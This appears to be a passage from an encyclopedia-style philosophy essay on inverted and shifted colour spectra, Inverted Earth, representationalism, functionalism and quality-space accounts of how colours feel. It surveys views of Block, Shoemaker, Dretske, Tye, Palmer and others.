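But externalism about thoughts doesn't settle what happens to her visual state. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, shows that the answer depends on which surroundings count. Applied to blue, his formula is roughly this:

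> Experiences of a certain type represent blue if and only if, in circumstances C, they would occur when, and because, something blue was in view.

Externalists disagree over what to put in place of C:

| Circumstances C | Who holds something like this | What the traveller's sky experience represents after fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Those typical for the perceiver when she has the experience | Block | Yellow |
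| Those for which her species' visual system evolved | Dretske | Blue |
| Those in which nothing has interfered with her vision | Michael Tye, since 2000 | Blue |

A representationalist can therefore answer Block in two ways. She can accept that the traveller's state comes to represent yellow and claim that its felt quality changes too, or she can deny that what the state represents ever changes.

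### Could the quality change without her noticing?

Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to argue for the opposite of Block's conclusion. In Harman's version the sky is orange, and someone who lives there has adapted to inverting lenses. Harman held that the sky looks orange to this person, although his brain is in the same state as that of someone looking at a blue sky on Earth. If Harman is right, the sky eventually looks yellow to Block's traveller, and the felt quality changes along with the signal.

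He then has to explain why she doesn't notice. Tye and William Lycan, another representationalist, suggested that her memories change as well. If what a memory represents also depends on present surroundings, she comes to remember the sky of her childhood as yellow. The sky now looks yellow to her and she remembers it always looking that way, so she concludes that nothing has changed.

Macpherson tests this suggestion by imagining a frequent flyer who commutes between Earth and Inverted Earth and wears her lenses only on Inverted Earth. She puts them in and takes them out in a grey room, so that no colours look wrong during the change. If her experiences represent blue on one planet and yellow on the other, her memories must switch on every trip, or she would notice the difference. But if the trips are very short and she pictures the sky she has just left the whole way, the quality of the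 image would have to change from blue to yellow while she was attending to it, without her noticing.

A traveller who moves only once poses a different problem. Nobody thinks her state switches instantly from representing blue to representing yellow, so for some time it must represent neither colour, or both equally. It is hard to think what quality such a state could have. Tye looked for another reply because of this problem, but it did not trouble Lycan.

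Bartlett objects that faulty memories would at most explain why the traveller failed to notice a change, if there were one. They give no reason to believe that the sky looks yellow to her. People who hear about Twin Earth readily agree that "water" has a different meaning there, even though nobody can detect the difference by introspection. But they tend to treat the traveller's failure to notice a change in her sensations as good evidence that nothing changed.

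Lycan also suggested that the change might be too slow to notice. Bartlett replies by imagining Kay, whose visual system surgeons have sharpened so that she can detect even a very gradual change in how things look. Suppose that after some years on Inverted Earth she says that tomatoes look different. Something in her body must have changed to make her say so, and that change could also explain why tomatoes look different, without reference to her surroundings. To keep the surroundings essential, Harman's followers have to say that nobody could notice the change, however sharp her senses. It is much harder to believe that someone's colours could be completely reversed without her being able to notice than that she might happen to miss it. Bain thinks that externalists can overcome the difficulties about memory and gradual change, but he doesn't claim that these difficulties give anyone a reason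 to prefer externalism.

### Could the signal stay the same?

Dretske agrees that the traveller comes to *believe* that the sky is yellow, since people can recalibrate their beliefs by learning. But he thinks evolution fixed what her visual states represent, and moving to another planet doesn't alter her ancestry. On his view, her experience still represents the sky as blue after fifty years, which is why it still has the blue quality.

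Tye's later view gives the same result without appealing to evolution. On this view, a state represents what it would track if nothing were interfering with the person's vision, and Tye counts the lenses as interference. If the traveller took them out, blue things would again put her in the state she is now in when she looks at the sky, so that state still represents blue. But it isn't obvious what counts as interference. Cataract surgery also puts a lens in the eye, and nobody thinks this makes the patient's vision abnormal.

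Lycan's position is harder to classify. Bain groups him with Dretske, while Bartlett finds that he doesn't commit to any particular account of what fixes content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) reports that Lycan and Dretske both accept that people who are alike molecule for molecule could experience different qualities. Lycan also appeals to functional role to explain why a visual experience of red has a felt quality but the written word "red", which also represents red, does not.

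If the signal never changes, the traveller sees nearly every coloured object as the wrong colour for the rest of her life, although she finds her way around as well as anyone. Macpherson argues that she is also wrong about her own experience. After forty years on the planet she says, "The sky looks blue to me." By then she uses "blue" to mean what her neighbours mean, so she is claiming that the sky looks yellow to her. But on Dretske's and Tye's views it looks blue, so she is badly mistaken about how the sky looks to her.

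Perhaps she means only that the sky looks the way yellow things usually look to her, which is true. Macpherson replies by imagining someone in a room where every object keeps changing colour, while changing lenses keep each thing looking its usual colour to him. He stays in radio contact with people outside. When he says that a tomato looks red to him, he seems to be right. But if he meant that it looks the way red things usually look to him, he would be wrong once he had been in the room long enough, because no single colour would usually cause that experience any more. Bain believes that, with a suitable account of colour concepts, externalists could avoid concluding that the traveller is wrong about her experience.

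### A creature with no history

Another problem with Dretske's reply is that it implies that Davidson's swamp duplicate has no colour experience. Macpherson reports that most philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the view.

Sydney Shoemaker also argued that if a creature could lack experience and still be convinced that it had some, nobody could know that they were not such a creature. Macpherson is not persuaded, because people may know their own experiences through a direct acquaintance that such a creature would lack.

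The duplicate poses a problem for functionalists even if we set aside self-knowledge. His states now play the same causal role as Davidson's. They respond to the same things and affect memory, thought and speech in the same way. If Davidson sees blue and his duplicate doesn't, felt quality depends on more than a state's current causal role. Dretske can answer Block only by also appealing to what similar states did for a creature's ancestors, which is very different from saying that a mental state is whatever does a certain job.

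The duplicate fares better under Tye's version, because nothing has interfered with his eyes. But this version has its own strange consequence, which Bain illustrates with an example. In it, a species very like ours lives in an undiscovered region of the Earth, but its members have corneas a millimetre thicker. The extra layer happens to be identical, atom for atom, to a pair of inverting lenses. The species evolved in the same light as we did, and its members call the same things "red" and "green". Len, who belongs to this species, looks at a red cube. So does Abe, an ordinary human who put in inverting lenses a moment ago. The two men are in practically the same physical condition from the cornea inwards. Yet on Tye's version the cube looks red to Len, because the state it causes in him normally goes with red things, and green to Abe, because in him that state normally goes with green ones.

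Bain accepts this result. He holds that the cube has only one colour, so he needs the result to explain why Len and an ordinary person without lenses can both be right about the cube. Anyone who thinks that how the cube looks depends on what is happening in the viewer now will find the result hard to accept, because the main difference between Len and Abe is whether the extra layer grew there.

### Stopping the role at the skin

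A functionalist who accepts neither reply can use short-arm roles, which leave out the sky and the cube. The traveller's retina receives the same stimulation on both planets, her brain passes through the same states, and she says the same words and makes the same movements. So the short-arm role of her sensation never changes. A short-arm functionalist can agree with Block that the felt quality stays the same, so Inverted Earth is no longer an objection to this form of functionalism.

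She has to count the inputs as beginning behind the lenses, at the retina or later. If they began at the outer surface of the lenses, the traveller's role would change, because yellow light now has the effects that blue light used to have.

But this makes signalling objective blue irrelevant to felt quality. If Block is right about what the sensation comes to signal, the same sensation, with the same short-arm role, signals blue on Earth and yellow on Inverted Earth. What it signals would then depend partly on its surroundings, so "signals blue" would describe what the sensation does in a particular place without explaining why it feels as it does.

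The functionalist could say that a blue sensation is one that *would* signal blue in the right surroundings. But then she again has to choose whether those are the typical, the ancestral or the undisturbed surroundings. So she can define the sensation by its role and give up the claim about signalling, or keep that claim and accept the problems that come with it. If she appeals only to "the function of the state", it is unclear which option she has chosen.

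### Two normal people and one green patch

Block has a related argument that doesn't need another planet. It starts from the disagreements about unique green among people with normal colour vision, which arise partly from slight differences in the lenses of their eyes and the pigments of their cones. In 1999 he used these disagreements in a paper called *Sexism, Racism, Ageism and the Nature of Consciousness*, whose title alludes to the fact that colour vision varies with sex, race and age. With two normal observers, Smith and Jones, the argument runs roughly as follows:

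One argument begins with Smith and Jones, who look at the same patch in the same light. It looks pure green to Smith and slightly bluish to Jones, so their experiences differ in felt quality. If what an experience represents fixes its felt quality, then their experiences represent the patch as having different colours. The patch cannot be both pure green and slightly bluish, so at least one of them is misperceiving it. But both have normal vision, and it would be arbitrary to say that either is wrong. So what an experience represents does not fix its felt quality.

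Philosophers call this the argument from *shifted spectra*. A representationalist can reject the fourth step and say that either Smith or Jones is slightly wrong, even if nobody will ever find out which. She then has to explain what makes that person wrong. This is hard because evolution is unlikely to have fixed exactly where green stops being bluish, and nothing is interfering with either person's eyes.

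An account based on what a state tracks seems to support Block. When Smith looks at the patch, he is in a state that, in him, occurs with things of just that shade, and the same is true of Jones. Both states therefore correctly signal the same shade, but they feel different. Bain could avoid a similar result for Len by denying that the cube looks different to Len than to an ordinary person, since both call it "red" and nothing they say suggests otherwise. That denial is much less plausible for Smith and Jones, because Smith says he sees no hint of blue and Jones says she sees one. A defender of the tracking account could point out that their states don't track exactly the same range of lights, because differences in the cones affect which lights look alike to each person. But this wouldn't explain why one state feels bluish and the other doesn't.

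Another suggestion is that both experiences represent the patch only vaguely, as some shade of green, so both are correct. If so, each experience has a quality more specific than anything it represents, which is close to what Block wanted to show. In later work on attention, Block considers a similar appeal to vagueness and replies that experiences don't seem vague in the way it requires. He uses "mental paint" for felt character that we can't reduce to the colours of objects or to the representation of those colours.

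Representationalists have also tried to explain how Smith and Jones could both be right by giving a different account of what their experiences represent. They first developed these replies for people like Nora, whose colours are fully inverted.

One option is to adopt Cohen's view that colours are relative to viewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to motion. A tomato in a lunchbox on a moving train is at rest relative to a passenger but moving relative to someone on the platform. Similarly, the patch could be pure green for Smith and slightly bluish for Jones. Shoemaker found this implausible, arguing that grass would not turn red if everyone's colour experience inverted overnight.

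Shoemaker proposed instead that experiences represent *appearance properties* as well as colours. On his view, Smith and Jones both represent the patch as having the same colour, but each also represents it as having a further property, which in one version is a disposition to produce a certain kind of experience. The patch can have both dispositions at once, so neither observer is wrong. The difficulty for a functionalist is that Shoemaker identifies each disposition by the felt quality of the experience it produces. Joseph Levine doesn't think this circularity is vicious, but he concludes that the account doesn't reduce felt quality to anything else.

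Chalmers takes a third approach, in which two experiences can represent the same colour in different ways, much as people can think of the same man as Cicero or as Tully. Smith and Jones could then represent the same shade under different *modes of presentation*. This explains how their experiences can differ without either being wrong, but what makes one mode of presentation bluish still needs explaining. The shade can't explain it, since both experiences represent the same one.

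Jakab (2001), in *Color experience*, concludes that colours cause our experiences but that the construction of the visual system largely determines what the experiences are like. For example, a pure light of 577 nanometres looks plain yellow to most people, while one of 590 nanometres looks orange, like a mixture of yellow and red. Neither light is a mixture, so nothing in the lights corresponds to the difference between a plain colour and a mixed one.

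That is evidence against explaining felt quality by what a sensation signals, but functionalists who rely on a state's total role inside the person can accept it. Smith and Jones describe the patch differently and would pick out different samples as pure green. Their visual systems also respond to it differently. Since they aren't functionally alike, these functionalists would expect the patch to look different to them.

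## Could two functionally identical people differ in how colours look to them?

Smith and Jones disagree about a green patch, so questioning them can reveal that they differ. In Locke's example, two men's organs differ in structure, so a violet produces in one man the idea that a marigold produces in the other, and vice versa. Both men use the usual colour words for the flowers and sort them correctly, so questioning them could not reveal the difference. Locke thought nobody could ever discover it, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body".

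Locke wanted to show that neither man's idea would be false, since each could use his ideas to tell the two kinds of flower apart. He was not attacking a theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nicolas Malebranche came close to the same idea about fifteen years earlier. Malebranche wrote of people who see an object as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other. He argued that if they had been born with only one eye, they would have believed they saw the same colours as everyone else.

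### Block and Fodor's argument

The story became an argument against functionalism in the 1970s. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, criticised the proposal that each type of psychological state is a state in a machine table. They objected that it leaves out the "qualitative" character of some states. It seems reasonable to say that nothing is a pain unless it feels like one, even if it is connected to a creature's other states exactly as pains are. For colour, the argument runs roughly as follows:

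One argument against functionalism has three premises. First, if functionalism is true, two people with the same functional organisation must be in the same types of mental state. Second, two such people could look at the same tomato yet have experiences that differ in felt quality. Third, experiences that differ in felt quality are mental states of different types. If all three premises are true, functionalism is false.

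Block and Fodor called this only a prima facie objection and described two possible answers. One is to deny step 2 by arguing that the laws of nature prevent a state's felt quality from changing unless its functional characteristics change too. They admitted that this might look like settling a factual question without investigating it, but thought it might be wise to wait for evidence. Such a law would answer the objection for a theory about actual organisms, but not for the claim that felt quality *is* a functional role, because that claim also covers possible creatures with different laws of nature.

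She could instead deny step 3. Block and Fodor suggest that if everyone turned out to feel something different when in pain, we might reasonably go on saying that they are all in pain, and that pain feels different to different people. Psychologists could then classify states by what they do and ignore the differences in quality. But someone who felt nothing would also count as in pain if one of his states had the right role, which Block and Fodor found totally unacceptable. In the case of colour, she would also give up explaining felt quality. Her answer may explain why Nora's state is a sensation of blue, but not why the sky looks to Nora as it does.

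### Alike in behaviour or alike inside

Locke's story doesn't establish step 2, because Locke stipulates only that the two men *behave* alike. That would be enough to refute behaviourism, but functionalists accept that different inner processes can lead to the same behaviour. For example, one child might multiply by repeated addition and another by remembering a table, and both might always give the right answer. If Locke's men differ inside in a similar way, a functionalist can agree that violets look different to them. The case would count against functionalism only if the men's inner states also had the same connections to one another and violets still looked different to them.

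Functional duplicates always behave alike, at least under the same laws of nature. So if someone with inverted colours would sort or match things differently from other people, she is not their functional duplicate and doesn't refute functionalism. Even if she would behave exactly as they do, she might not be their duplicate, so evidence about behaviour can damage the critic's case more easily than it can support it. It is hard to judge whether she is a duplicate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody has ever worked out a detailed functionalist theory of any mental state.

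The functionalist must also decide how alike two people have to be to count as functionally identical. Block and Fodor point out that if one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another "darn", they are in different states by the standard of a strict machine table. Their pains would then be of different types, which is absurd. But if the functionalist adopts a looser standard, critics will find it easier to describe two people who meet it but whose sensations feel different.

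### How a simple test would expose Nora

An inversion is harder to hide when we consider lightness and saturation as well as hue. A half-turn of the hue circle keeps all the distances between hues the same, but the full range of colours forms a lopsided solid, with white at the top, black at the bottom and the most vivid colours on the outside. It is lopsided because yellows are most vivid when they are light, whereas blues and reds are most vivid when they are darker.

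Suppose Nora's inversion is a half-turn of the hues, and that in other respects she sees and judges as other people do. An experimenter shows her a lemon, a vivid blue tile and a row of grey cards numbered from 0 for black to 100 for white. He asks her to find the grey that is as light as each object. To take some illustrative figures, a normal observer might choose 80 for the lemon and 35 for the tile. What Nora does depends on exactly what the half-turn exchanges:

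- It may give her the whole experience that other people have of the tile when she looks at the lemon, including its lightness. She will then choose 35 for the lemon and 80 for the tile. She can't have learned to use the word "light" backwards, because the grey cards look to her as they do to everyone else.
- It may change only the hue. The lemon should then look blue to her while remaining as light and vivid as before, but human colour experience contains no blue like that. The nearest is a pale blue, so she will say that the lemon looks washed out.

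A test of hue alone could also reveal Nora's inversion. People can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between yellow and green. The Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours, reflects this by spacing five hues equally around a circle: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The purples between blue and red take up two-fifths of the circle, while the hues between yellow and green take up one-fifth. Nora's inversion exchanges these two ranges, so she has too few yellow-green qualities to give each purple its own. Some purple cards that look different to her neighbours will look identical to her.

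Such differences might be tiny, so an inversion that the encyclopedia calls "behaviourally detectable" may be impossible to discover in practice. The term means only that the people concerned have different dispositions.

### Palmer's three inversions

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer described three inversions that avoid the problem of light yellows and dark blues. Each reverses one or more pairs of opposite colours.

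| What is reversed | What happens to a vivid yellow | An asymmetry that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | It stays yellow | There are more hues between red and blue than between green and blue |
| Blue and yellow, black and white | It becomes a dark blue | Dark yellow is brown, but dark blue is still blue |
| All three pairs | It becomes a dark blue | There are more hues between red and blue than between green and yellow |

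Reversing only red and green may be the most promising option, because it leaves yellow and blue unchanged. But the purples would have to change places with the blue-greens, which take up only half as much of the Munsell circle. Red also seems warm, perhaps not just because people associate it with heat. Someone who sees glowing embers as other people see grass might not find the colour of the embers warm.

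Palmer thought that vivid reds and greens were similar enough in lightness for a red-green inversion to go unnoticed. In *Spectrum Inversion*, Ross reports Justin Broackes's reply that they are different enough for the inversion to be detectable. To correct the difference, black and white would have to change places too, and Broackes thought that people could detect any such reversal.

Palmer's second inversion already includes this exchange. It also has a problem with brown, which looks like a different kind of colour from yellow, not just a darker yellow. If a row of cards starts with bright yellow and gradually darkens, most people will at some point stop calling the cards yellow and start calling them brown. To someone with this inversion, the row would look like a dark blue gradually becoming lighter, with no comparable break.

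Reversing all three pairs exchanges the purples with the yellow-greens, as Nora's half-turn did. Pink is also a problem, because a bluish red that loses saturation becomes pink, which looks qualitatively different from the original colour, whereas a greenish yellow that loses saturation still looks much the same.

A reversal of black and white might be hard to hide. To someone with reversed lightness, a lamp would look blacker as it got brighter, yet it would still dazzle her and help her to read. She might find that strange, although perhaps not if she had never known anything else. Ross notes that Palmer seems to dismiss this worry but gives very little support for doing so.

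If these objections succeed, normal human colour experience couldn't be inverted without some change in behaviour. But functionalists can't rely too much on very small differences, because people with normal vision also vary slightly in how they sort colours. If every such variation changes the type of sensation someone has, hardly any two people share the same type. If small variations don't matter, functionalists need another reason to rule out an inversion whose effects on behaviour are just as small.

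### Creatures with more symmetrical colours

Shoemaker responded to the asymmetries by considering simpler forms of vision. People know roughly what it would be like to see only black, white and grey, because they have watched black-and-white films. These shades can be inverted in an obvious way, by swapping white with black and each light grey with a matching dark one. For convenience, Shoemaker assumed that a similar swap was possible for the full range of colours, but he didn't think anything essential depended on this.

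Block also appealed to imaginary people, as he had earlier for Inverted Earth. English speakers call light red "pink" but have no such everyday name for light green, possibly because of human genes. There might be people with experiences very similar to ours who found both colours equally natural to name, and perhaps genetic engineers could produce them. If such people could be inverted duplicates of one another, functionalism would be false even though human beings could not be inverted duplicates.

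It is unclear whether we can remove an asymmetry in behaviour without changing the experiences. People may have a special word for pink because pink looks so different from red. If so, people who felt no need for the word might not experience pink as we do. Block needs only some possible creatures with symmetrical colours, so he can let the qualities of their experiences differ from ours. But we then know less about what we are imagining.

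C. L. Hardin, a philosopher who brought colour science into these debates, doubted that such imagined creatures tell us much. Ross thinks this is too dismissive if it means we should ignore them altogether. He thinks considering what is possible helps people think about problems that scientists can't yet tackle, including felt quality. But he allows that Hardin may have meant only that findings about colour should limit what we accept as possible.

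Kalderon and Hilbert, in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* (2000), argue that every possible version of the inverted-spectrum argument is unsound, and hold that any arrangement of qualities must be asymmetrical. In their theory, what a colour experience represents depends on its conceptual role, roughly its part in the perceiver's thinking, and what it represents determines how it feels. If so, it is hard to see how two qualities could have exactly matching roles and still differ.

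That won't persuade a critic, who thinks that a sensation's quality can vary independently of its functional role. The shades of grey seem to be arranged symmetrically. To show that they aren't, one would have to find a difference between black and white that remains when the two are swapped. If Broackes is right that any such swap is detectable, that difference exists, and Shoemaker's simplest example fails.

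### From conceivable to possible

A story can be free of contradiction and still describe something impossible, as the example of gold and its atomic number showed. So even if a story about functionally identical people with inverted colour experiences is coherent, it doesn't follow that such people are possible. Block and Fodor seem to have inferred the possibility from the coherence.

Ross distinguishes nomological, metaphysical and logical possibility. Something is nomologically possible if the laws of nature permit it. Something logically possible is still metaphysically impossible if the nature of the things involved rules it out. Functionalism is a claim about the nature of mental states, so a metaphysically possible pair of inverted duplicates would refute it, even if the laws of nature prevented such a pair from existing.

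A critic might say that when she imagines Nora, she not only finds no contradiction but also has a positive impression that Nora could exist. Philosophers sometimes compare this impression to Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas. But people can have the same impression about thinking rocks and minds without bodies. A functionalist, who thinks these are impossible too, has little reason to trust the impression about Nora.

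Byrne, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inverted qualia, makes the same point about conceivability here as he does about Block's imaginary people. If conceiving of a counterexample were enough to refute functionalism, a critic could more simply conceive of a functional duplicate with no experience, and if it isn't enough, the critic can't rely on it for inverted duplicates either.

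There are two ways to resist Byrne's point. Shoemaker held that inverted duplicates are conceivable but duplicates without experience are not. Others could say that inversion is biologically possible, so we have a better grasp of it than of mindless duplicates or thinking rocks. But human colours seem too asymmetrical for inversion, and creatures with more symmetrical colours may be as remote from us as the mindless duplicates and thinking rocks.

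Ross also shows that the method may support a conclusion its users don't accept. In his variation on a story of Block's, someone has an operation that inverts her colours. Years later, the surgeon finds that her brain has reversed the effects, but she says that strawberries still look the way limes used to look. If we accept her description, two physically identical colour experiences can have different felt qualities, which counts against physicalism as well as functionalism. Block and Shoemaker reject that conclusion because they both think that felt qualities are properties of the brain. They could say that her memory is at fault, but a functionalist can say the same about Owen's.

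The answer depends largely on how far we should trust introspection. Palmer treats it as the authority on how colours feel. David Rosenthal, whom Ross cites on the other side, thinks introspection can mislead us about the nature of the mind. If Rosenthal is right, inversion stories may appeal to us because introspection has misled us.

### Does it make sense to compare two people?

All these arguments assume that the sky either does or doesn't look the same to Nora as it does to her neighbour. Frege and Schlick rejected that assumption. On what Shoemaker calls the *Frege-Schlick view*, a person can compare her own experiences at different times, but comparing felt qualities between people makes no sense. The logical positivists sometimes used the inverted spectrum as an example of a claim that was meaningless because nobody could verify it.

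Robert Stalnaker has defended the view without relying simply on verification. Comparisons of preferences could make sense within one person's life but not between two people. Ann may prefer tea to coffee more strongly than she prefers coffee to water, but it doesn't follow that there must be a fact about whether she likes tea exactly as much as Ben does. Felt qualities might likewise have a place among one person's experiences without there being any further fact about whether they match someone else's.

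Anyone who rejects comparisons of felt quality between people must still accept that tomatoes look red to most people, which is plainly true and does compare one person with another. They must therefore deny that the felt quality someone gets from a tomato is just the property of being an experience in which something looks red. They can then say that tomatoes look red to both Nora and her neighbour while rejecting the question of whether the two felt qualities match.

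If the Frege-Schlick view is correct, step 2 of the argument against functionalism makes no sense when it is about two people. But this doesn't establish functionalism about felt quality, because the functionalist claim that duplicates have the *same* felt quality is also a comparison between people. The view would rule out a counterexample to functionalism, but it would also rule out part of what functionalists wanted to claim.

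Shoemaker's reply begins with the four-step argument, which moves from a change in how colours look to one person to a difference in how they look to two people. He also identifies each particular colour quality with a neurophysiological property. If he is right, whether Nora and her neighbour share a quality depends on whether their brains share the relevant property. A supporter of the Frege-Schlick view could answer that the same neural property might contribute differently to different people's experiences, but she would have to reject his identification.

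A drawback of Shoemaker's position is that it allows differences between people that no ordinary behaviour would reveal. Ross reports that Shoemaker accepted this as a limited version of the problem of other minds. Behaviour can still show what people believe and want, and even which colours look similar to them, but not the particular quality each colour has for them.

Schoettle (2009), in *The Inverted Spectrum*, gives the example of a person who is physically identical on two occasions, in physically identical surroundings, but whose perceptions represent colours differently. Schoettle uses it to defend the positivist conclusion that philosophical questions about what constitutes the identity of a colour experience are meaningless. The argument is supposed to be a bigger problem for philosophers like Chalmers than for Dennett, who could define colours by their relations to one another.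 But functionalists should be cautious about accepting the example, because if the person's physical state and surroundings are the same on both occasions, his functional organisation presumably is too, so it can't explain the difference in what he represents.

### Differences between real people

Some differences in colour experience appear to be real. Cohen's range for unique green, 490 to 520 nanometres, matches what Hurvich and colleagues found in 1968 among 50 people with normal colour vision. A change of 15 nanometres is enough to make unique green look distinctly bluish or yellowish. So a light of 505 nanometres would look yellowish to someone whose unique green is at 490 and bluish to someone whose unique green is at 520.

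People with normal colour vision who choose different lights as pure green don't refute functionalism, because they are not functional duplicates. On the Frege-Schlick view, their different choices also don't show that one person's qualities are shifted relative to another's. But the variation is a problem for a functionalist who wants to define the sensation of pure green by the lights that cause it. A definition that fits one person won't fit another who chooses differently, and a definition loose enough to fit both will include lights that look bluish or yellowish to one of them.

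*Pseudonormal vision*, a condition that nobody has detected, would be closer to Locke's example. Some people are red-green colour-blind because their medium- and long-wavelength cones contain the same pigment. Either kind of cone can have the other's pigment in place of its own. Someone who inherited both changes would have the two pigments swapped. She would still have three pigments in three kinds of cone, so she could tell red from green and would learn the colour words normally. But a tomato would affect her long-wavelength cones as it affects other people's medium-wavelength cones, and vice versa.

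Nida-Rümelin argued in 1996 that pseudonormal vision could be an actual case of inverted qualia. Palmer thought a very small number of people should have it, and Ross finds the biological argument for it plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that actual red-green inversion of this kind now seems unlikely, but that the hypothesis should still give some philosophers pause, since vision scientists took it seriously.

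Finding such a person would not prove that red things look green to her. Ross points out that we would also have to assume *phenomenal internalism*, the view that felt quality depends only on what happens inside a person. Nida-Rümelin thinks colour science relies on this assumption, so the success of the science supports the assumption. Ross disagrees, because he thinks scientists' claims about how colours feel depend on disputed philosophical views about introspection. A representationalist who takes surroundings into account could say tomatoes look red to this woman because her experience represents them as red.

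A functionalist could even accept internalism and deny that the woman's colours are inverted. Since birth, the brain state that grass causes in other people has had a different role in her. Tomatoes cause it, and it makes her think of the word "red", strawberries and fire engines. Tomatoes therefore look red to her if felt quality depends on the role, but green if it depends on the particular brain state. Her existence would show that pigments can change places, but we would need another reason to decide which description of her experience was correct.

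## Can the pattern of similarities among colours fix how each one feels?

A woman with swapped cone pigments would, like other people, still judge a tomato to be closer in colour to an orange than to a lawn. Some philosophers and scientists think that such facts settle how the tomato looks to her. On their view, the felt quality of red is a place in a network of similarities, near orange and pink and far from green. If her experience of tomatoes has that place among her other experiences, tomatoes look red to her, whatever pigments her cones contain.

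Functionalists have good reason to like the view that a colour's similarities to other colours fix how it feels. How alike two colours look affects which colours people match, confuse and remember, so psychologists can chart the similarities without knowing what any single colour is like for anyone. If a colour's place in this pattern were enough to fix how it feels, an account of causes and effects would capture the feeling too.

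### Qualities as places

Philosophers call the network a *quality space* because it can be drawn as a space in which each quality is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the qualities seem. An experimenter can build it by asking people simple questions, such as whether a red card looks more like an orange card or a green one. With enough answers, a computer can use a technique called multidimensional scaling to place the cards that people judged similar close together.

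Austen Clark took this approach in *Sensory Qualities* (1993). Byrne describes the book's main task as giving a broadly physicalist theory of spaces like the colour solid. David Rosenthal starts from what a creature can tell apart. On his account, someone who can distinguish two shades by sight must have visual states that differ in a corresponding way, and a state's place among those differences fixes its quality. He allows that someone can have such states without being aware of them, so his "mental qualities" include more than felt qualities.

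Neuroscientists have since taken up the idea, including Naotsugu Tsuchiya's group, which studies what it calls *qualia structures*. Johannes Kleiner has written of a "structural turn" in the science of consciousness. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) describe how a quality could be defined by its relations to other qualities. The redness of red would consist in facts such as its being more similar to the quality of orange than to that of blue.

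Byrne finds it odd that Clark counts "a red colour" among the qualities of sensations, since the red that people see seems to belong to objects such as tomatoes. Someone who says that red is more like orange than like green may be comparing the colours that things appear to have, rather than her experiences of them. This is no problem for a representationalist, who thinks that how things appear fixes the felt quality of the experience. Anyone else needs a further argument that the similarities among apparent colours match those among felt qualities.

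### What makes two experiences alike

Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, used a more cautious version of the idea to defend functionalism against Block and Fodor. He accepted that if spectrum inversion is possible, nobody can define a particular colour quality functionally, because another quality could have played the same role. But he thought a functionalist could define what it is for two experiences to be *alike* in quality.

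Shoemaker defines similarity between experiences by the beliefs they cause about objects. Defining it by the belief that the experiences themselves are similar would be circular, because no one could understand that belief without already knowing what similarity between experiences is. When two mugs on a shelf give a man similar experiences, he tends to believe that the mugs are similar, and he will reach for either if he wants one of that colour. Shoemaker proposes that whatever relation between the experiences has this effect is their similarity in quality, and that their difference in quality is the relation that tends to make him believe the mugs differ.

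Shoemaker can then say, roughly, what it takes to see something as blue:

> A person sees something as blue if and only if (a) she has a set of qualitative states that correspond to colours, with similar states for similar colours, (b) something blue has put her in the state that corresponds to blue in her, and (c) she therefore believes that something blue is in front of her.

Nora meets these conditions when she looks at the sky, and so do her neighbours. The definition requires each of them to have *some* quality that goes with blue, but it doesn't specify which one. Shoemaker concludes that functionalists can define the class of felt qualities, and what counts as sameness or difference within it, but not each individual quality. Similarly, someone with a balance but no marked weights can tell which stones weigh the same without knowing what any of them weighs.

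The definition also works most easily within one mind. Shoemaker considers experiences that a person has, or correctly remembers having, at the same time, since together they can affect what she believes. Nora's experience of the sky and her neighbour's never jointly affect one person's beliefs. One could call them alike if they *would* make someone who had both believe that the objects were alike. But Nora's experience would first have to be transferred to her neighbour unchanged, and Dennett's story of the upside-down plug shows how hard it would be to know whether it had been.

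### Four colours and six distances

Shoemaker leaves the individual qualities undefined because he thinks that two of them could exchange roles. Whether they could do so without changing the pattern of similarities depends on the shape of that pattern. In an example with invented distances, red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order round a square, with neighbours 1 apart and opposites 1.41 apart. The table shows what happens when two of the distances change.

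| Pair | Perfect square | Red and blue further apart | Red and yellow also closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Yellow–green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green–blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red–blue | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Red–green | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Yellow–blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rearrangements that leave every distance unchanged | 7 | 1 | 0 |

In the perfect square, red and green can swap places without changing any distance, because each is 1 from yellow and 1 from blue. Someone with these two qualities swapped would give the same answer as everyone else to any question about which colours are more alike. Six other rearrangements, such as a quarter-turn of the square, also preserve all the distances.

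Increasing the distance between red and blue to 1.3 rules out swapping red and green, since that would put green 1.3 from blue instead of 1. Only one rearrangement still preserves all the distances, which is to swap red with blue and yellow with green. Red and blue remain 1.3 apart, and the distance from red to yellow becomes the distance from blue to green, which is also 1.

When the distance between red and yellow falls to 0.8, this exchange fails too, because blue and green are still 1 apart. Each colour now has its own set of distances. Green, for example, is the only one that is 1 from two of the others and 1.41 from the third, so someone given four unlabelled points could identify green by measuring the distances between them.

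Real colours are related in more ways than these. Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, considers someone whose experience of the rainbow is reversed, so that she sees purple things as other people see red ones. She would make the usual judgements of similarity on a simple colour circle, but she would pick out purple as a unique hue and red as a mixture. Once Palmer requires unique hues to change places only with other unique hues, eight arrangements of the circle remain, including the original, which is the same number as for the perfect square. In the full colour solid, asymmetries like those that would expose Nora rule out more of these arrangements.

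Tsuchiya and Hayato Saigo have defended the step from relations to qualities with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory, which is a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, explain that by this lemma an object's relations to all the other objects in its category characterise it completely, up to isomorphism. The category's structure therefore does not distinguish two objects that have all the same relations.

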